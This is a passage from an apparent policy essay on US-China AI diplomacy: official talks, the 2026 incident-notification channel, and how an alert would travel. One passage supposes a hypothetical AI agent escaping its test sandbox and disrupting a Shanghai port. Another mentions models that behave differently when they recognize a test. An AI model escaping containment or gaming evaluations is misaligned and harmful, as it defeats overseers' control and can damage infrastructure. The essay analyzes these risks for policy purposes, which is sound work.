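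Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that the single sentence took more than a year to negotiate. The Chinese were skeptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing with Washington would distance Beijing somewhat from Moscow. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, writes that the two governments also set up a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024. DefenseScoop reported that other unofficial experts were discussing the subject too, including the group that met in Thailand that May.

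Forrest's version does not fit these dates. By the time the American glossary came out, less than three months before Lima, the negotiation was already well under way. The claim about groundwork is possible but unproven. The experts reached their understanding at least seven months before the presidents did, and perhaps years before, but this doesn't show that either government took the idea from them. The American government had evidently thought of it on its own.

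If the dialogue made a difference, it probably did so in Beijing. Chinese officials who distrusted an American proposal might have accepted it more readily once Chinese scholars had examined it in private and found no trick. No Chinese official has publicly confirmed this. When a reporter in Lima asked why Beijing had changed its position since Seoul, Sullivan replied that he could not speak to its decisions. Sullivan has reason to stress official diplomacy, since he ran it, and in his 2026 article he calls unofficial talks valuable but no substitute for it. The evidence supports no more than Kahl's modest wording.

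### Infrastructure and pathogens

Hass and Kahl call infrastructure and pathogens "areas of mutual vulnerability". Their examples of infrastructure are hospitals, dams, water treatment plants, power grids and air traffic control. They do not say who the attacker would be, and the prospects for agreement depend heavily on that.

If the attacker is a terrorist or a criminal, both governments are potential victims. A pathogen can spread from one country to the other, and the same software runs in hospitals in both. Edelman said in the July 2026 Brookings podcast that both countries clearly worry about such capabilities reaching non-state actors, and that Chinese counterparts had raised the combination of AI and biology.

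The two governments do not share this interest when one of them is the attacker. In Lima, Biden raised deep concerns with Xi about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure, according to the White House readout. A government that wants access to its rival's power grid in case of war will not willingly explain how it looks for weaknesses. In 2015 the two countries agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage, but Kimmel calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because it depended on intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge.

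The danger from cyberattacks has grown a great deal since the essay appeared. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that it would not release the model to the public. The announcement made both governments feel vulnerable, and MacCarthy and Schonander call it the turning point for reviving the official talks. Anthropic gave selected organizations access so they could repair their systems first, and the program grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries. It included no Chinese institution, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, which left China less able to protect itself.

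The evidence for pathogens is less direct. When Anthropic released a related model, Claude Fable 5, in June, it added safeguards against sensitive questions about biology as well as cybersecurity. The company evidently took the risk seriously, but this does not show how much the model would have helped an attacker. Xiao, in the Tsinghua CISS collection, reports a fear among scientists that small groups or even individuals could gain abilities once limited to advanced state laboratories. The Center for American Progress lists the same danger alongside cyberattacks that could cripple infrastructure.

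Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six people involved in unofficial talks or AI safety, to rate twelve topics for feasibility and value. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue. One was nuclear risk, and the other was using new models to repair flaws in open-source software, the freely available code on which much of the world's computing depends. Nuclear risk, AI help with weapons of mass destruction, controls on biological risks and the threat from non-state actors all came near the top when Kimmel combined both groups' ratings for feasibility and value.

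Thirteen people, drawn largely from one diplomat's contacts, are a small sample. But the preference for repairing shared software makes sense, because it would protect hospitals in both countries without either country having to admit what its hackers do. The repairs would require close cooperation, because anyone who learns of a flaw before the repair is ready can exploit it.

MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts from both countries to compare how they test models for dangerous abilities and how they limit the harm. The experts would not bargain, and each country would be free to act on what it learns. This is a sensible way to start, but open models will make it harder. Nearly all of China's models are open, so users can download and alter them without the developer's knowledge. A safeguard against questions about pathogens is of little use if the user can remove it. MacCarthy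 and Schonander advise Washington not to press China to restrict such models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry. They suggest joint work on making open models safer, but admit that nobody has solved the technical problem. If it remains unsolved, the governments will have to either accept the risk from open models or quarrel over restricting them.

### Synthetic media

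Hass and Kahl raise four questions about AI-generated media but don't answer them. They ask how the governments can establish where a deepfake came from and what its makers intended, how they should label AI output, what state behavior is acceptable, and which channels they should use to clarify intentions when a video from one country spreads in the other.

Dong takes up much of this in the Tsinghua CISS collection, observing that disinformation has barely entered the two countries' discussions on AI and usually comes up as an accusation. Dong sees timing as the main danger, because a convincing video takes minutes to make, while forensic experts may need days or weeks to verify it. Within hours, the public is angry and diplomats have protested. Governments that distrust each other tend to assume the worst about anything unclear, so a stranger's video can look like an operation by the other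 state.

Attribution is difficult because it involves several questions. An investigator may discover which program made a video without learning who used the program. An American could make a deepfake with a Chinese tool, or a Russian could post one through an account that appears to be Chinese. Even an investigator who finds the person may not know whether a government gave the order, or whether the purpose was to swing an election, make money or play a joke. Intelligence agencies may know more, but they are reluctant to show a rival how they found out.

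Dong wants the two countries' technical standards to work together so that source labels on images from either country remain readable in the other. An investigator could then trace the tool that made an image and see whether anyone had altered the file. This would help with the easiest part of the problem, clearing up honest confusion. But labels don't record motives, and a hostile operator can strip them out or use a tool that doesn't add them.

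Dong also proposes that the governments consult for a few hours during a major incident before either responds politically. The model is the Washington-Moscow hotline, which the two governments set up in 1963 after one of Khrushchev's messages in the Cuban missile crisis had taken nearly twelve hours to receive and decode. Dong concedes that a leader can hardly tell an angry public to wait. A standing agreement would make waiting a little easier, since the leader could point to a procedure instead of seeming to hesitate.

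The third proposal is for each country to publish more of its official records in machine-readable form, so that chatbots have credible sources on matters such as Taiwan. Dong is concerned that future influence operations may target the models people get their answers from. That concern is real, but the proposal is weaker than the other two. The two governments' official records on Taiwan contradict each other, and many Americans would regard a large release of Chinese government documents as an influence operation in itself.

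None of Dong's steps answers the hardest of Hass and Kahl's questions, which is how to limit what states may do. Each government would want to stop the other's operations without describing its own. Kahl offers a small part of an answer in his reply to Sisson. He suggests that neither country use AI to fake or manipulate official communications between them, and that they agree on ways to verify a text or a voice. Both would have good reason to keep that promise even while trying to influence each other's public. In a crisis, a forged call from a defense minister could mislead the government that receives it and leave the other government unable to convince it that a real call is genuine.

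## Holding official talks and agreeing on ways to warn each other

The two governments held their first meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, 39 days after the essay appeared. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation, which included Commerce Department officials. The White House said the Chinese delegation included officials from the ministries of foreign affairs, science and industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither side listed anyone from a defense ministry, so the delegations were poorly suited to discussing military AI.

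The American co-chairs, Chhabra and Center, worked on technology, while their Chinese counterpart, Yang Tao, ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to the Chinese readout translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs. The Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry, and the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI. The Geneva talks thus partly became what Webster and Hass had warned of, a place to air grievances.

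Each delegation explained how it saw AI's risks and what it was doing about them. The Americans wanted to keep building an international consensus on safe and trustworthy AI, while the Chinese wanted the United Nations to lead. Both accepted that AI brings opportunities and risks, and reaffirmed what their presidents had decided at Woodside. They announced no agreement and no date for another meeting. The talks still met the modest hopes a senior American official had expressed in April.

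### Two years without a second meeting

Sullivan and Wang agreed in Beijing in August 2024 to arrange a second round of talks, but it had not taken place when Biden left office in January 2025. Explanations for this are partly guesswork. The Geneva talks had left officials no unfinished task that required another meeting. Beijing wanted relief from chip controls, which Washington would not discuss, and the two governments had agreed on the Lima statement on nuclear weapons without a second AI meeting.

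The change of president probably mattered more. The Trump administration spent much of 2025 in a dispute with China over tariffs and rare earths. Interest in talks returned in April 2026 with Claude Mythos, which gave both governments an immediate danger they could discuss without involving their armed forces.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

After the Beijing agreement of May 2026, officials discussed AI on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China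 propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Li called the talks "not bad", but Beijing did not say that day whether it accepted the proposal.

Finance and trade officials had taken over the talks from the diplomats and security officials of 2024. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that He and Bessent led the two delegations. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The mechanism was then in its eighth round, so its leaders know each other and meet often. But neither the Treasury nor a vice premier responsible for the economy commands any weapons, and the arrangement puts AI in the same talks as tariffs.

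After Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the US and China announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident.

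The White House also announced that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), still used "artificial intelligence". The difference may be harmless, but many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people, so someone who took "super intelligence incident" literally might not count a mistake by an ordinary chatbot or a targeting program. The experts wrote two glossaries to expose such differences.

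The Geneva disagreement over global rules also persisted. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reported. Two days after the announcement, the Chinese foreign ministry again described the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

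On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He expected the two countries to compare how they evaluate and test advanced models before release, and how they keep human judgment in command. He also hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Hass and Kahl give a similar reason for holding talks.

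Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This appears to go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but Bessent described the agreement in two ways. He said humans had to be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but he also said they had to be involved before either side launches a "major military operation". A patrol drone that fires on a fishing boat by mistake might break the first rule but not the second.

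The Chinese account is vaguer. Xiong (2026) reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* that Xi called on the two countries to guard together against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. That account contains no military pledge or reference to the incident channel. Until Beijing confirms Bessent's version, it is safer to treat the pledge as an American description of a conversation. In Lima, by contrast, the White House put an agreed sentence in writing.

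Much else was still undecided in early December. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported two days before the summit that officials had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Bessent leads the US side, but Beijing had not clearly named anyone to lead its own, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么?* (2026). The two governments had also promised a session of the dialogue in November, which Bessent expected to be in Shenzhen, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). Neither government appears to have published an account of one, so the leaders' conversation may have taken its place. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

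### How a warning would travel

Huxiu retells an 18 September CNN report about a near miss that spring, during the conflict between the United States and Iran. An American special operations analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft took off and troops assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst found the chatbot's report baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it did not know of the case.

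The leaders had already agreed on a dialogue in May. Huxiu suggests that this story produced the channel, because the New York talks began two days later, but neither government has made that connection. If troops had boarded the ship, a channel could have helped Washington explain why. It would not have prevented the mistake, because the Americans did not yet know they were wrong.

Warning the other government takes five steps: someone detects the incident, officials decide whether it is serious enough to report, they reach a contact in the other capital, they send a message, and the other government replies.

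Suppose an American company is testing how well an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, can find flaws in software. On a Saturday evening in California, the agent escapes from its test environment. Three hours later, on Sunday afternoon in China, it disrupts the computers at a port near Shanghai, and the cranes stop. The company's engineers notice the escape on Sunday morning in California, eight hours after the cranes stopped. They shut the agent down and find a Chinese address in its records.

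Detection has already taken eight hours, and Washington still knows nothing unless the company calls. A government can only pass on what it knows, so the channel depends on rules or habits that make companies report quickly. Open models make reporting even harder, because a Chinese developer may never find out what its model did on someone else's computers, and Beijing could honestly have nothing to report.

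Next, officials must decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. Bessent's proposal covers incidents that could affect national security, but a stopped port in China does not obviously threaten American security. If the officials argue until noon on Monday in Washington, 34 hours will have passed since the cranes stopped. According to Huxiu, the governments had not settled who decides that a threat is serious, and Beijing did not want Washington to set the threshold alone. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster, wanted the November talks to settle which model behavior counts as a serious loss of control, which incidents to report, and how fast. The account had spoken to people involved in the negotiations.

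A threshold based on facts that engineers can see within hours would work better than one based on national security. For example, each government could promise to warn the other whenever an AI system has escaped its operator's control and reached a computer in the other country. The Americans would then have had to call Beijing on Sunday morning, before anyone knew how much the incident mattered. The drawback is that there would be more trivial alerts. Officials could borrow wording from the Brookings and Tsinghua experts' work on "loss of control".

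The warning then has to reach someone who will answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defense ministers, and Beijing declined even though a line already existed. In the port case, the message goes out at one o'clock on Tuesday morning in Shanghai. A trade official's office may be empty at that hour, and anyone there would still have to find the people who protect the port's computers.

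A useful message would give the time of the escape, the addresses the agent used, the flaw it exploited, and whether any copies are still running. But describing the flaw would also show Chinese hackers how to get into similar systems elsewhere and how capable the American agent is. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers an October panel where Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, suggested handling this problem by starting with "selective sharing" of limited information, some of it already public, and building from there. The first message about the port could omit the flaw and still help the Chinese engineers block the right addresses.

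Beijing's reply should confirm receipt, ask for what its engineers need and, ideally, say that it will hold off on retaliation while they investigate. By Tuesday, though, Chinese investigators may have traced the intrusion to American servers and blamed an intelligence agency. As the players in the Thailand war game found, blaming an algorithm then convinces nobody. A message on Sunday would have been easier to believe, because the Americans would have admitted something Beijing might not yet have known. The argument over the threshold does more damage in this case than any technical fault.

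Yuyuan Tantian also wants consequences for a government that fails to report. That seems premature, because the other government would have to prove what it knew and when, and the best evidence would often come from spying.

Hass and Kahl ask a narrower question about channels for deepfakes. In an AI incident, the country where the system came from may know the most and can volunteer a warning. With a deepfake, the country where the video is spreading usually notices first and has to ask the other government, which may know no more about who made it. The same office could handle both, but an agreement to report escaped agents would not oblige either government to answer questions about a video. Neither government's published summary of the September agreement mentions synthetic media.

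### What form the talks should take

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has proposed a standing AI dialogue modelled on US-China maritime talks. Under a 1998 agreement, officers from both armed forces meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air, including dangerous encounters. People who meet regularly know whom to call and can review a near miss once tempers have cooled. But Beijing cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. A standing dialogue on AI could stop in the same way, probably during the kind of crisis in which the two countries would need it.

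MacCarthy and Schonander's technical exchange would require less of the diplomats. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the October panel that experts could compare ways to evaluate the risk of losing control of a model, to test models that behave differently once they recognize a test, and to build test environments that models cannot escape. Such an environment would have prevented the port incident. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, went further and proposed that the governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the talks closer to regulation, which the Trump administration has resisted.

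Xiao Qian makes the smallest proposal, which is for the governments to name emergency contact points. They could do so within weeks, and it would fill the gap in the September agreement that matters most in an emergency. But contacts who have never discussed a threshold or rehearsed a message would still waste hours, so the proposal works best together with one of the others. The sensible order is probably to name the contacts, agree on a simple threshold, and let technical experts improve both. The governments could then make the dialogue permanent without waiting for a crisis to find out what they had missed.

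Most of these designs stop well short of arms control. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, told the October panel that arms control was the wrong framework for now because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He preferred to discuss standards, principles and guidelines. Sheehan hoped for something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition.

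### Objections to official talks

Official talks should give officials something to produce, such as a list of contacts or a definition of an incident. That is the best reply to sceptics, who can point to Geneva as proof that such talks turn into a list of complaints. Geneva was one meeting, but the only one for which both governments published detailed accounts. Officials at the New York talks had a task of this kind, and the channel followed within a week. The commerce ministry's account of the same round also covered tariffs, so the relationship did not depend on AI alone.

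Export controls are a more serious problem. Greer kept them out of the September talks, though Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen the subject. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules in the week of the Shenzhen summit, and the summit went ahead, which suggests that the two subjects can be kept separate for a while. But Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that chip disputes remained unresolved there, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the détente. Because the dialogue is already part of the trade mechanism, Beijing can easily suspend it in response to a chip rule. An incident channel should therefore keep working even when the dialogue is suspended, but neither government has publicly promised this.

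Other critics fear that talks would help a rival. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks China would catch up, and at the Shenzhen gathering he opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent, who also wants American companies to keep their lead, replied on CNBC that requiring human involvement in major military operations has nothing to do with competition. He is right about that rule, but technical exchange carries more risk, because a good test of whether a model can hack a power grid also shows a developer which skills to train. Officials could share how they contain models and keep their hardest tests secret.

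Official talks can be worthwhile even when the officials offer little. Chan argued that they matter because they give the Chinese side a "green light from the top" to engage. Edelman told Hass in the July podcast that talks need a shared interest, not trust, and this applies equally to official talks. It does not resolve Gregory Allen's complaint about the Chinese military's absence. Finance and trade officials still ran the AI talks in 2026, while work on military crisis communications went ahead separately.

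The public record of what the governments took up matches the essay's agenda only in part.

| Subject in the essay | Geneva, May 2024 | Talks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight of military AI and the law of war | Not mentioned in either readout | Bessent reported a pledge on human involvement; China's account has only a general call for human control; neither mentions the law of war |
| Threats to critical infrastructure | Not named | Not named, though the incident channel could cover them |
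| Help with making pathogens | Not named | Not named |
| Deepfakes and other synthetic media | Not named; the Americans raised misuse of AI in general | Not named in either government's summary of the September agreement |
| Human control of nuclear use (an expert agreement, not an agenda item) | Not mentioned | No separate statement; the presidents had endorsed it at Lima in 2024 |
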